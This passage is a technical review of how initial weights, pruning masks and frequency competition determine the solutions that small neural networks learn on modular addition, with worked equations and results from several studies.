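A mask may fail in a new network simply because the neurons are in a different order. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so two networks could learn the same solution with their neurons in different orders. A mask copied directly from one to the other would then cut the wrong connections.

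To test this explanation, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, rearranged the mask before moving it:

1. Train two full networks, A and B, from different starting weights.
2. Prune A over several rounds to obtain a mask.
3. Match each neuron in A with the neuron in B that responds most similarly to the training images.
4. Rearrange A's mask according to these matches.
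5. Apply the rearranged mask to B's early weights and train again.

They tried this both from B's initialization and from later checkpoints. Researchers commonly rewind a network to an early checkpoint instead of to its starting weights, because larger image networks often yield no winning tickets when rewound all the way. The results below are test accuracies on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each is an average over three runs of a ResNet20 network with 90% of its weights removed.

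| Width and rewinding point | A's mask on A's weights | A's mask copied to B | A's mask rearranged for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, initialization | 89.45% | 88.47% | 88.59% |
| Standard width, epoch 25 | 91.43% | 88.78% | 89.97% |
| 16 times as wide, initialization | 95.59% | 95.37% | 95.58% |
| 16 times as wide, epoch 25 | 96.19% | 95.66% | 96.11% |

At initialization, the original weights gave the standard network an advantage of only about one percentage point, and rearranging the mask made almost no difference. By epoch 25, the advantage had grown to 2.65 points, and rearranging the mask recovered nearly half of it. Much of the fit between mask and weights therefore developed during the first 25 epochs. In the wider network, the rearranged mask did about as well as the original ticket, probably because neurons are easier to match when there are more of them, but the differences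 in that network are small compared with the variation between runs.

Adnan and colleagues trained B in full to find the matching, so the rearranged mask draws on B's training as well as A's and isn't a pure test of what A learned. They report that a usable match can be found earlier in B's training, but this still requires some training of B.

Trying this on modular addition would raise another difficulty, because matching neurons assumes that both networks reach roughly the same solution with their neurons in a different order. If A uses frequencies 14 and 35 while B uses 20 and 41, B has no neurons that correspond to A's. An experimenter could restrict the test to pairs of networks that happen to share their frequencies. The test would need to measure time to generalization, since small differences in final image accuracy don't measure a grokking delay.

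Adnan and colleagues also retrained one ticket five times with different data orders. The resulting networks disagreed on 3.5% of test images on average, compared with 9.3% for networks pruned independently from different seeds. Retraining a ticket thus tends to lead back to much the same solution. The comparison does not show whether the mask or the shared early weights are responsible, because it includes no unpruned networks trained repeatedly from the same start.

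Minegishi and colleagues measured Fourier entropy, which is low when a network's weights concentrate on a few frequencies. A grokked ticket's entropy fell much sooner than the full network's, which shows that waves formed early in the ticket. This result doesn't establish whether the ticket ended up with the same frequencies as the network it came from, because two networks can have equally low entropy and use entirely different frequencies.

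### Several tickets from one initialization

Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, found that training twice from the same starting weights did not give nearly the same mask, as it should if those weights determined the ticket. They drew five sets of starting weights for each of three image-recognition set-ups and pruned each set in five separate runs, letting the batch order and other sources of randomness vary.

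The five masks from one initialization overlapped about as much as random masks would. When each mask keeps half of a layer's weights, about 6% of a mask's connections would appear in all five by chance. In the network trained on pictures of clothing, about 7% did in most layers and 10% in the first. The weights' initial ranking was also mostly unrelated to their ranking in the finished ticket.

When Grosse and Backes removed some of the randomness from training, the masks overlapped more than expected by chance, even between networks trained on different sets of images from the same starting weights. The starting weights therefore seem to influence the mask, but ordinary training noise was enough to hide that influence.

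These experiments suggest that a random network contains many possible tickets, and that training noise helps decide which one pruning finds. But some of the differences between tickets may be superficial. Grosse and Backes argue that the tickets are not just rearrangements of one network, because no two gave identical outputs. That rules out an exact rearrangement, but two networks could have neurons in closely matching roles and still give slightly different outputs. Grosse and Backes did not first try to match the neurons, whereas Adnan and colleagues later did.

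Their networks also trained for only 15 epochs, on random batches. Many grokking experiments use the whole training set for every step, which removes batch noise, so masks from repeated runs of those experiments might overlap much more.

### How close the starting weights are to the solution

The toy study mentioned above measures the influence of the starting weights more directly. Its networks learn logical rules made of clauses, each of which is true when four particular inputs are all on. A neuron that counts as evidence for a clause should give all four inputs positive weights, and one that counts against it should have one positive and three negative weights. The study calls these sign patterns codes, and measures how many signs are wrong in a given set of four weights before training. For example, (+, +, −, +) is one sign away from the all-positive code.

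The main comparison used a layer with 512 weights, half of which the mask removed. It looked at the places where the full network ended up with a finished code, and asked how many of them began with at most one wrong sign:

| Starting state | Final code sites with at most one wrong sign |
|---|---|
| Full network at initialization | 59.4% |
| Random mask, initialization | 45.6% |
| Ticket mask, initialization | 66.6% |
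| Ticket mask, rewound to epoch 10 | 76.7% |

The first row involves no mask, so it is the cleanest evidence about initialization. In the full network, 59.4% of the places that ended with a code started within one sign of it, compared with 38.9% of all places. Training was more likely to build a code where the random weights already resembled one.

In the places that mattered to the full network, the ticket mask raised the share of near matches to 66.6%, and a random mask lowered it to 45.6%. Across all places, the share was about 37% with either mask, so the ticket mask did not produce more near matches overall. The improvement partly reflects the training that produced the mask. Ten epochs of ordinary training then added ten percentage points.

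A near match in the starting weights did not guarantee that a code would form there. In the full network, some near matches were lost during training, mostly in neurons that had many others, and some codes formed where the starting weights were further from a match. A retrained ticket also often had a clause's code in a different neuron. An account that relies on individual lucky weights would miss this competition between codes for space.

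The differences in accuracy were smaller than the differences in closeness. The ticket reached 76.7% test accuracy from initialization and 76.9% from epoch 10, so the closer start at epoch 10 brought almost no gain. A random mask reached 73.6% and the full network 77.1%. After retraining, the ticket had recovered 53% of the full network's codes in their original places, compared with 20% for the random mask, so the mask also influenced which solution the network reached.

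In one trained example, removing weights from the untrained network was enough to build part of the solution. With a mask that kept a quarter of the first layer's weights, the network got 85.6% of test cases right before any retraining and 96.3% afterwards. Each feature in this model depends on a sum over many weights, so deleting some can turn a poor pattern into a good one. The near matches in a ticket may therefore not have existed before pruning.

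The study also applied the ticket mask to fresh random weights, a combination missing from the grokking experiments. The mask lost part of its advantage, so both the mask and its original weights contributed in this setting. These networks learned small logical formulas with no reported grokking delay, so the result offers a prediction for modular addition that still needs to be tested there.

### Transformers with mostly untrained weights

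Zhong and Andreas (2024) also tested what random weights can do without training. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, they froze the middle of a two-layer transformer at its random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the output layer, which scores the possible answers.

On addition modulo 199, these networks consistently reached 100% test accuracy across ten random restarts when they used 1,024-dimensional embeddings. With 16-dimensional embeddings, their median accuracy was only 1.3%, compared with 97.2% for a fully trained network of that size. The trained embeddings placed the input numbers on circles, as in fully trained networks. Training only the output layer gave 0.4% test accuracy, so the random middle layers could not add until the network had learned suitable embeddings.

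The hidden ability that Zhong and Andreas found differs from a winning ticket because the calculation used a small number of directions, each spread across many neurons. The ten most important directions accounted for 72.9% of the variation in the embeddings, while the ten most active individual neurons accounted for 2.8%. A method that removes individual connections could easily miss such a solution.

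If almost every random draw of starting weights works at a large enough width, as the consistency across restarts suggests, the draw cannot explain why one seed generalizes and another does not. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) reports similar evidence for one part of the network. Transformers in that study learned modular addition even when random, untrained values determined how strongly the input symbols influenced one another.

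The random initial weights seem to matter more when the frozen part has to do the nonlinear computation. *Sparsity Moves Computation* froze either the attention layer or the feed-forward layer of a small transformer and trained the rest on modular addition with five seeds. The standard network reached 100% accuracy with frozen attention but averaged 3.9% with a frozen feed-forward layer.

One variant used a gated linear unit, which multiplies two transformed copies of its input together, as its feed-forward layer. With that layer frozen, accuracy averaged 58.5% with a standard deviation of 46.4 points, so some seeds did very well and others almost completely failed. The study suggests that the random layer occasionally happens to provide combinations of inputs that attention can use. That would be a literal lottery, decided before training, but five seeds are too few to estimate the odds.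 A seed may also change more than the frozen weights. Reusing each frozen layer with several new draws of everything else would show whether the same layers succeed each time.

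## How frequencies compete inside a single neuron

Pruning experiments use a trained network to find out which starting weights were useful, whereas He et al. begin with the starting weights and predict what training will do to them. For a simple network learning modular addition, they derive equations for how training changes the frequencies inside each hidden neuron. Under certain assumptions, they can use these equations to predict from the starting weights alone which frequency will come to dominate the neuron. The result concerns which solution a network reaches.

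### A neuron as a mixture of waves

The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron has an input weight θ[x] for every number x from 0 to p − 1 and an output weight ξ[j] for every possible answer j. To process x + y, the neuron adds the two input weights, applies an activation function σ to the total, and multiplies the result by each output weight. Its contribution to the score of answer j is:

ξ[j] · σ(θ[x] + θ[y])

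The proofs use the quadratic activation, σ(z) = z². Most of the experiments use ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A neuron's starting weights look like noise, but any list of p numbers is also a sum of waves plus a constant:

θ[j] = α₀ + Σₖ αₖ cos(2πkj/p + φₖ)

ξ[j] = β₀ + Σₖ βₖ cos(2πkj/p + ψₖ)

The sums run over the frequencies k = 1 to (p−1)/2. The magnitudes αₖ and βₖ give the height of each wave, and the phases φₖ and ψₖ give the position of its peaks. With p = 23, each sum has 11 magnitudes, 11 phases and a constant. That is 23 numbers for 23 weights, so the sum is just another way of writing the same weights. A randomly initialized neuron contains some of every frequency, but after training a single frequency makes up nearly all of its weight pattern.

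For a frequency to help, its input and output waves have to fit together. Squaring the sum of two input waves gives, with w = 2πk/p:

(cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ))² = 2cos²(w(x−y)/2) · [1 + cos(w(x+y) + 2φ)]

The result contains a wave in x + y with phase 2φ, twice the input phase. Multiplying it by the output wave, cos(wj + ψ), produces a term proportional to cos(w(x+y−j) + D), where D = 2φ − ψ. If D is 0, this term is highest at the right answer, j = x + y. If D is 90 degrees, it adds nothing to the right answer's score, and if D is 180 degrees, it lowers that score.

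Phases of φ = 50° and ψ = 70° give D = 30°. With φ = 20° instead, D is −30°, which is equivalent to 330° and just as close to alignment as 30°. The phase misalignment is therefore the smaller of D and 360° − D. In their main text, He and colleagues print the larger of the two, which would give a perfectly aligned frequency the largest misalignment, but their proof uses the smaller.

### The equations for growth and alignment

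When all the weights are small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, 1/p. Each neuron then changes almost independently of the others. Waves of different frequencies are also orthogonal, so training can change one without changing the rest. Together, these two facts reduce the training of a large network to a separate set of three equations for each frequency in each neuron. A prime marks a rate of change:

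- **α′ ≈ 2pαβ cos D.** The input magnitude grows in proportion to both magnitudes. A change to the input weights affects the answer only through the output weights, and because of the squaring, it has more effect when the input weights are already large.
- **β′ ≈ pα² cos D.** The output magnitude grows with the square of the input magnitude, because the output weights act on the squared input.
- **D′ ≈ −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.** The misalignment shrinks towards zero, and it shrinks faster when the weights are larger.

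The equations describe gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. Time t corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so at a step size of 0.001, one unit of time is 1,000 steps.

Each wave can be pictured as an arrow whose length is the wave's magnitude and whose direction is its phase. Training keeps adding small arrows to it. The part of each added arrow that points along the existing one lengthens it in proportion to cos D, and the sideways part turns it in proportion to sin D. Additions to the output wave point in direction 2φ, so they pull ψ towards 2φ. Additions to the input wave point in direction ψ − φ, which pulls φ towards half of ψ.

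The main text of He et al. has a minus sign between 4β and α²/β, but the derivation in the appendix gives a plus. The plus must be right because the two phases turn in opposite directions, so both movements reduce the misalignment. With a minus, any frequency whose α was more than twice its β would drift away from alignment.

Suppose p = 23, both magnitudes are 0.01 and D is 30 degrees. Then α grows at 0.0040 per unit of time, β at 0.0020, and D falls at 33 degrees per unit of time. The waves come close to alignment before either has grown much.

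If D is more than 90 degrees, cos D is negative and the magnitudes shrink at first. But D keeps falling, and the magnitudes start to grow once it drops below 90 degrees. If both magnitudes start equal, the output magnitude never falls below about 71% of its starting value. Under these equations, bad alignment therefore delays a frequency's growth but does not eliminate the frequency.

### Why a small lead grows

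He and colleagues prove that α² − 2β² stays constant under these equations. A frequency that starts with α = √2·β therefore keeps that ratio. If it is also perfectly aligned, with D = 0, the equation for β simplifies to β′ = 2pβ². For p = 23, this is β′ = 46β², and its solution is:

β(t) = β(0) / (1 − 46β(0)t)

Suppose that one neuron contains frequency 4 with a starting output magnitude of 0.011 and frequency 9 with 0.010. The lead grows as follows:

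| Time | Frequency 4 | Frequency 9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 1.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 1.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.046 | 0.032 | 1.41 |
| 1.8 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 2.12 |
| 1.9 | 0.285 | 0.079 | 3.59 |

Each frequency's percentage growth rate is proportional to its magnitude, so frequency 4, which starts 10% larger, also starts out growing 10% faster in relative terms. As it gets larger, it grows faster still, and the ratio between the two magnitudes rises above 1.10. Under ordinary exponential growth, both would grow by the same percentage in each unit of time and the ratio would stay constant. Frequency 9 never shrinks, and nothing that happens to frequency 4 slows its growth. The two compete only in the sense that one of them will make up most of the neuron's weights.

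In the formula, the magnitude of frequency 4 becomes infinite at t = 1.98 and that of frequency 9 at t = 2.17. No real magnitude becomes infinite, but these blow-up times are useful for comparing frequencies. The table illustrates the approximate equations, which hold only while the weights are small and the network assigns all answers about equal probability. If every neuron in a network of 512 had an aligned output magnitude of 0.285, the equations would already have stopped applying, because the network would assign the right answer hundreds of times the probability of any wrong one.

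### When all frequencies start with equal magnitudes

With random starting weights, frequencies differ in both magnitude and alignment. To prove a result about the winner, He and colleagues make the magnitudes equal. Their Corollary 6.1 assumes the following:

- The neurons use quadratic activation.
- The network trains by gradient flow on the complete table of p² sums.
- The weights are small enough for the approximate equations to hold.
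- Within each neuron, every frequency starts with the same small magnitude κ in both layers, and the phases are random.

The frequency with the smallest starting misalignment then comes to dominate the neuron. In the corollary, a frequency is dominant once the output magnitude of every other frequency is below a chosen fraction of its own. This takes at most on the order of log p/(pκ) time, so it takes longer when the weights start smaller. The time limit holds with probability approaching 1 as p grows. It can fail when two frequencies start almost equally well aligned, because the better-aligned one then takes longer to become dominant.

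The proof compares two frequencies in the same neuron. A better-aligned frequency grows faster, and a larger frequency aligns faster, so an advantage in either alignment or magnitude reinforces the other. If all the frequencies start with equal magnitudes, then in every pair the one that starts better aligned becomes larger and stays larger, so the order of the frequencies by starting alignment is also their order by magnitude at every later time.

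Alignment decides which frequency wins here only because the starting magnitudes are equal. Under the same equations, a frequency that starts 90 degrees out of alignment blows up at the same time as a perfectly aligned one if its starting magnitudes are about 21% larger. Independent random weights easily produce differences of that size between frequencies, so in an ordinary network starting magnitude probably matters more than the corollary suggests, at least among frequencies less than 90 degrees out. Beyond 90 degrees, the extra magnitude needed rises steeply, because the frequency's magnitudes shrink at first while its phase turns toward alignment.

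Alignment alone also makes one frequency clearly dominant rather late. With p = 23, the two smallest of 11 random misalignments are typically about 15 and 30 degrees. If these two frequencies start with equal magnitudes, the better-aligned one has to grow to about 55 times its starting size before it is twice as large as the other, and to about 490 times before it is ten times as large. Some simulations by He and colleagues use a starting magnitude of 0.02. In that case, the larger magnitude would pass 1 before it was double the other, and the small-weight approximation would have failed well before then. The corollary therefore applies cleanly only to networks with extremely small starting weights.

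### From squared activations to ReLU

Quadratic activation makes the mathematics manageable, but He and colleagues report that it often trains badly. A few neurons whose phases happen to start well aligned grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. Their lead grows like the one in the table, but it is between neurons rather than frequencies. ReLU networks train more evenly, so most of the experiments use them.

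One experiment suggests that ReLU and quadratic networks reach similar solutions. After training a ReLU network on addition modulo 23, He and colleagues replaced its activation function without changing any weights. The network still got every sum right with z², z⁴ or |z|. With z or z³, accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly chance for 23 possible answers. ReLU(z) equals half of z plus half of |z|, and the z terms cancel across neurons with evenly spread phases. The remaining |z| term, like z², is the same for z and −z. This result supports using a quadratic activation to study the trained network, but it is weaker evidence that the competition during training follows the same equations.

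Under ReLU, the frequencies in a neuron are no longer fully independent. When He and colleagues started neurons with a single frequency each, small amounts of other frequencies appeared during training. For example, a neuron that started with frequency 1 also developed some of frequencies 3 and 5 in its input weights and of 2 and 3 in its output weights. They prove that, for large p, the push towards a multiple of the main frequency weakens with the square of that multiple, so the push towards five times the main frequency is on the order of 1/25 as strong as the push towards the main one. This explains why a neuron keeps its dominant frequency once it has one, but it doesn't prove which frequency becomes dominant when a ReLU neuron starts with all of them.

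Their evidence on that question is a plot of every frequency in one neuron. The eventual winner starts with a fairly large magnitude and a small misalignment, and it grows slowly at first and then rapidly. The plot illustrates the mechanism, but a single neuron is not enough to tell how often the starting weights predict the winner.

### Deriving the waves from the data

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) report a test over many neurons in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. They also address the objection that the earlier derivation splits the weights into waves from the start because researchers had already found waves in trained networks. Their derivation begins with statistics of the training data instead.

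For each first number x, a table records how often each second number y occurs with each answer z. In modular addition, this table is a shift, because the answer is y moved x places around the circle. A shift changes the shape of most patterns, but it only multiplies the waves by a number. The waves are therefore the table's eigenvectors, and they are the same for every x. The leading terms of the training equations depend on these tables, so the waves also grow independently of one another in the weights.

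The calculation also shows why the starting weights can be decisive. The complete addition table multiplies a wave of any frequency by a number of the same size, 1/p, so only the starting weights distinguish one frequency from another.

Wang and colleagues study a network with separate input weights for the first and second numbers, so each frequency has three magnitudes instead of two. The equations otherwise have the same form. Every term in their alignment equation has the same sign, which supports the plus sign in the corrected equation above. Wang and colleagues show that the frequency with the earliest blow-up time comes to dominate a neuron. This rule is more general than Corollary 6.1 because it covers frequencies that start with different magnitudes.

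The equations also include weight decay, so a frequency disappears unless it grows faster than weight decay shrinks it. In the example with frequencies 4 and 9, frequency 4 initially grows at a relative rate of 46 × 0.011 = 0.506 and frequency 9 at 46 × 0.010 = 0.46. If weight decay shrinks both at a relative rate of 0.48, frequency 4 grows and frequency 9 dies out. The 10% difference in starting weights then determines which frequency survives, whereas without weight decay it would only determine which one was larger.

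The same threshold applies to whole neurons. In a network with 2,000 hidden neurons learning addition modulo 113, Wang and colleagues found that most neurons shrank towards zero under weight decay. Each of the few that grew had one dominant frequency.

To test the predictions, Wang and colleagues gave 50 neurons the same starting weights in two systems. One was a network trained on the complete table for p = 7, with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, as its activation function. The other followed only the simplified equations. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and in 93% of those, it was the same in both systems. With three possible frequencies, guessing would be right about a third of the time.

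This is the most direct evidence that a neuron's starting weights determine its frequency through the proposed mechanism. The equations predicted well even with starting weights of a typical size of about 0.14, well above the range of extremely small weights. But the test covers only about 25 neurons and three frequencies, and it excludes neurons that never settled on a frequency. With p = 113, there are 56 frequencies, so close competitions should be more common and the winner harder to predict. The experiment also used the whole table at every step, which removed batch noise that could have changed the result.

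The approach extends to other tasks, such as XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and returns a 1 wherever their digits differ. For XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, the data tables share a different set of patterns, made of equal positive and negative values instead of smooth waves. Wang and colleagues predicted that neurons would specialize in these patterns and observed this within 200 passes through the data, so competition between independent patterns is not limited to modular addition.

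Wang and colleagues estimate that random labels weaken the push towards the waves in proportion to the share of wrong labels, and that leaving examples out adds random errors that average to zero over many possible training sets. But in any single training set, those errors could slightly favour some frequencies, so when frequencies are closely matched, the winner might depend on the data split as well as the starting weights. The equations describe only the largest terms in one phase of training, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the approximation holds throughout.

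### When the data favour some frequencies

The starting weights have so much influence here partly because of how the inputs are encoded. In all the experiments described so far in this section, each number has its own input weight, which amounts to a one-hot code, a list of p entries with a single 1 in the position for that number. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies modular addition with other codes. It uses an arbitrary list of p values to represent 0 and shifts that list cyclically by *a* places to represent the number *a*. The network must output the shifted list for the sum.

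Such a list is a mixture of waves, and some can be stronger than others. In one experiment with p = 20, Kunin and colleagues built the list from frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. A quadratic network with 18 hidden neurons learned frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5, and the error fell in three steps with long plateaus between them.

In their theory, training from very small weights alternates between two processes. All neurons start dormant, with weights too small to affect the output noticeably. Each dormant neuron turns towards the pattern that best matches the remaining error, and grows as it turns. When some neurons become large enough to affect the output, they quickly reduce the error as far as they can, which removes one frequency from it. The neurons still dormant then turn towards the strongest frequency left.

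The estimated minimum wait before the next frequency appears is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes this minimum eight times as long if the dormant neurons start at the same size. The resulting drop in error is proportional to the square of the strength, so in the experiment with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, the three frequencies account for about 76%, 19% and 5% of the initial error.

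Kunin et al. conclude that, from almost any starting weights, a dormant neuron aligns with the strongest remaining frequency. This claim is probably too strong for individual neurons. In their equations, the push towards a frequency depends on how much of that frequency the neuron already contains, so a neuron made almost entirely of frequency 3 would get hardly any push towards frequency 1. He et al. likewise prove that a neuron started with a single frequency keeps it during early training.

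A frequency that is stronger in the data has an advantage, but the starting weights can overcome it. When one frequency is twice as strong as another, the push towards it is eight times as large. If the two were equally well aligned, the weaker one would need starting magnitudes roughly eight times larger to dominate the neuron, and random weights only occasionally produce such a difference. With a one-hot code, every frequency has the same strength, and a starting magnitude 10% larger can be enough to dominate. The starting weights therefore matter most when all frequencies are equally strong.

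### Every frequency in a wide network

Even with a one-hot code, the random draw may have little effect on which frequencies the whole network contains. When He and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23, all 11 frequencies appeared. They used AdamW and the complete addition table, so this experimental result falls outside the corollary's conditions.

Under the lottery mechanism, a wide network should have neurons for every frequency. If the phases are random and the data favour no frequency, each neuron is equally likely to end with any of the 11. A network with 512 neurons should then have about 47 for each frequency, and in most runs the count for any one frequency would fall between 34 and 60. The chance that a frequency gets no neurons is negligible. With only ten neurons, about four of the 11 frequencies would be missing on average, and a new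 seed would usually change which ones.

In the wide network, the seed determines which neurons carry frequency 4 and roughly how many do, but some neurons carry it in every run. Neuron 1 might carry frequency 4 in one run and frequency 9 in another. The order of the neurons doesn't affect the output, so two such networks could compute almost the same function even if a different frequency won in nearly every neuron.

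Full coverage also gives the network a simple way to combine its neurons. A single neuron's contribution includes unwanted terms that depend on its phase. These terms cancel when the neurons for each frequency have evenly spread phases. He and colleagues calculate what remains if all frequencies have equal numbers of neurons with equal magnitudes. For 5 + 4 modulo 23, the right answer, 9, gets the highest score, 10 and 8 (twice 5 and twice 4) come next, and all other answers tie for last. Scaling up the weights widens the gap between 9 and the rest, so the network can become as confident as training requires.

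He and colleagues also built networks of 128 neurons directly from ideal waves and varied the number of frequencies while keeping the neurons equally strong. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and nearly zero with all 11. Spreading the 128 neurons across all 11 frequencies was the most efficient arrangement they tried.

Coverage on this scale occurs in wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on every example. But the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used only five of its 56 frequencies, so competition within single neurons cannot alone determine which frequencies survive in a whole network.

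## Which frequencies and algorithms a whole network keeps

Whether a network keeps every frequency depends partly on its architecture. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs kept them all. Adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding cut the number to a handful, though the study leaves the reason open.

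If a network keeps only a few frequencies, its starting weights might determine which ones. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, tested how well the starting embedding predicts which frequencies a trained network keeps.

### From 29 frequencies to a few

Their network learns addition modulo 59, which allows 29 frequencies. It turns each number into a 128-value embedding, joins the two embeddings end to end and passes the result through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Training runs for 30,000 steps on 80% of the pairs, with a strong weight decay of 0.5.

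Each of the 128 positions in the embedding holds one value for every number from 0 to 58. These 59 values form a pattern that splits into waves, just as a neuron's input weights do. The signal of frequency k is the total squared size of its waves over all positions:

signalₖ = Σⱼ |Fₖⱼ|², where Fₖⱼ = Σₙ E[n, j] · e^(−2πikn/59)

Here E[n, j] is the value at position j in the embedding of the number n. The random starting embedding contains all 29 frequencies in similar amounts. With normally distributed starting weights, their signals vary by only about 9% around the average, so the strongest typically starts about 20% above average. By the end of training, three to five frequencies have large signals and the other signals have shrunk almost to zero.

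Ding and colleagues drew ten starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, redrawing the dataset and the starting weights of the hidden and output layers (the MLP) each time. A frequency's starting signal had a correlation of 0.85 with its survival rate, the share of the 50 networks that kept it after training.

That figure describes survival rates, not the outcomes of single runs. If four of 29 frequencies survive, the average survival rate is 14%, and a frequency with twice the average rate still disappears in 72% of runs. Averaging over 50 trials removes much of the variation from the MLP and the data, so starting signals can predict the rates well even if they predict the survivors of any one run poorly. Ding and colleagues note that a large starting signal does not always lead to survival.

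The rest of the variation may come partly from the MLP's starting weights, which are also part of the initialization, or from the data. The experiment redrew both together, so the remaining variation shouldn't be attributed to training noise alone. A prediction from both the embedding and the MLP weights might be much better than one from the embedding alone. Measuring training noise would require repeated runs with the whole initialization and the data held fixed, and separating the sources of variation would require the crossed experiments described later.

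### Changing a frequency's starting strength

The correlation alone does not show that signal strength causes survival. To test this, Ding and colleagues strengthened or weakened the signal of one frequency in a random embedding, left the others unchanged, and trained from the result. A frequency whose initial signal was far above average survived in nearly every run, while one that started far below average rarely did. This is good causal evidence, although the largest changes go well beyond the differences that arise by chance in an embedding of this size.

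They also built embeddings with only two strong frequencies and set all the others to about a millionth. The stronger of the two always survived, and the weaker one survived more often when its signal was closer to the stronger one's. But sometimes a frequency that had started near zero grew back and became part of the solution.

Ding and colleagues do not explain these revivals. The revivals may come from the ReLU activation, which He and colleagues found adds small amounts of other frequencies to a neuron, or from an incomplete training set. Either way, a frequency absent from the starting embedding can still appear in the final network.

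Over the first few steps, weight decay shrinks every frequency's signal, and the frequencies that shrink least are also more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used the starting signal and the change at step 4 predicted which frequencies survived with 83.8% accuracy. But only three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, so a classifier that always predicted that a frequency would not survive would be right 83 to 90% of the time. Ding and colleagues do not report testing the classifier on equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors, which would lower the accuracy of guessing to 50%. Without that information, the 83.8% is weak evidence that the two measurements can identify the survivors. The early change also depends on the MLP and the training data, not just on the starting embedding.

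### Why one frequency is not enough

A single wave barely separates the right answer from its closest rivals. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* proves how many frequencies are enough when a network picks them at random. Suppose that the modulus is n and each of m frequencies adds a wave of height 1 to the scores. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm if

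m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.65, so five frequencies are enough for a lead of more than 0.5. For n = 3,481 (59²), eight are enough. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained transformers and MLPs followed the same pattern in the study.

How useful a frequency is also depends on which others the network has. With p = 59, frequencies 1 and 2 together give the right answer a score of 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 1.97. Frequencies 1 and 8 separate the two better, because the right answer still scores 2 but the highest-scoring wrong answer gets only 1.68.

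Ding and colleagues tested small sets directly. With every frequency but one removed, the network could not add. With two its loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. They then trained networks from embeddings that contained only one or two frequencies:

| Frequencies left in the starting embedding | Result of training |
|---|---|
| The strongest survivor of an earlier run | Other frequencies grew back, and the network ended with four. |
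| The two strongest survivors of an earlier run | The network learned with these two alone, and sooner than from the full embedding. |
| One or two chosen at random | The network struggled and ended with at least three. |

Two frequencies can therefore be enough, but it matters which two. Differences in starting signal probably don't fully explain why, because all 29 frequencies typically start within about 20% of the average. The successful pair may have combined well, or suited the MLP and the training data. Ding and colleagues chose the pair using a finished run, as is done with a pruning mask, so its success partly reflects what training had already selected in that run.

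### How weight decay and embedding size change the number

When Ding and colleagues trained a network without weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalize. As they increased weight decay, the number of surviving frequencies gradually fell. This fits the survival threshold that Wang and colleagues derived for single neurons. The same starting embedding can therefore lead to different numbers of surviving frequencies, depending on the training settings.

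Larger embeddings had the opposite effect, with more frequencies surviving as the embedding grew from 16 to 128 values per number. Ding and colleagues compare the embedding to an ecosystem's resources, where more resources support more species. Another possible reason is that the frequencies' signals start closer in size in a larger embedding. Their typical spread is about 25% of their average with 16 values and 9% with 128.

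A large enough random embedding also contains all 29 frequencies in usable form. If each number has at least 59 random values, some weighted sum of those values reproduces any chosen wave exactly. When Ding and colleagues froze the embedding and trained only the MLP, test loss was sharply lower for embeddings with more than 59 values than for those with somewhat fewer. Since every frequency is usable at initialization, that cannot explain why a network keeps frequency 14 and not 15.

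### A model of frequencies that help or hinder one another

In the single-neuron equations, a strong frequency outgrows a weak one without slowing it down. Ding and colleagues looked for effects between frequencies in the whole embedding. They started from the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey, and which multiply the sizes of two populations together. This version fitted the measured growth rates closely but became unstable when they used it to calculate a whole training run. A simpler linear model worked better:

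dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ

Here xᵢ is the signal of frequency i, and Aᵢⱼ is the effect of frequency j on the growth of that signal. If Aᵢⱼ is positive, frequency j helps the signal grow, and if it is negative, frequency j hinders its growth. They fitted the model to the first 1,000 steps, because weight decay accounts for most of the change after that. The fit remained good when they used Lasso, which sets most of the coefficients to zero, and the remaining coefficients included both helpful and harmful effects.

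Ding and colleagues estimated the model's 870 coefficients for 29 frequencies from the training curves that the model then reproduces, so the coefficients can already contain information about which frequencies survived. They are also not direct evidence that one frequency affects another, since something in the MLP can make two signals rise and fall together. A better test would be to enlarge one frequency at initialization and measure how the survival rates of the others change.

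### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks can use the same frequencies but combine them differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, use the name Clock for the method that Nanda and colleagues found, which places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. They also found networks that average the two points on the circle instead. The average lies inside the circle, so they call this method Pizza. For a single frequency, the two methods score a candidate answer c as follows:

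- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor makes Pizza unreliable for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average lies close to the centre. With p = 7 and frequency 1, the right answer scores 0.901 for 5 + 4 but only 0.223 for 1 + 4. Frequency 2 spaces the numbers differently and raises the score for 1 + 4 to 0.901. In a Pizza network trained on addition modulo 59, keeping one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and keeping three gave 91.4%. A Clock network reached 100% with three.

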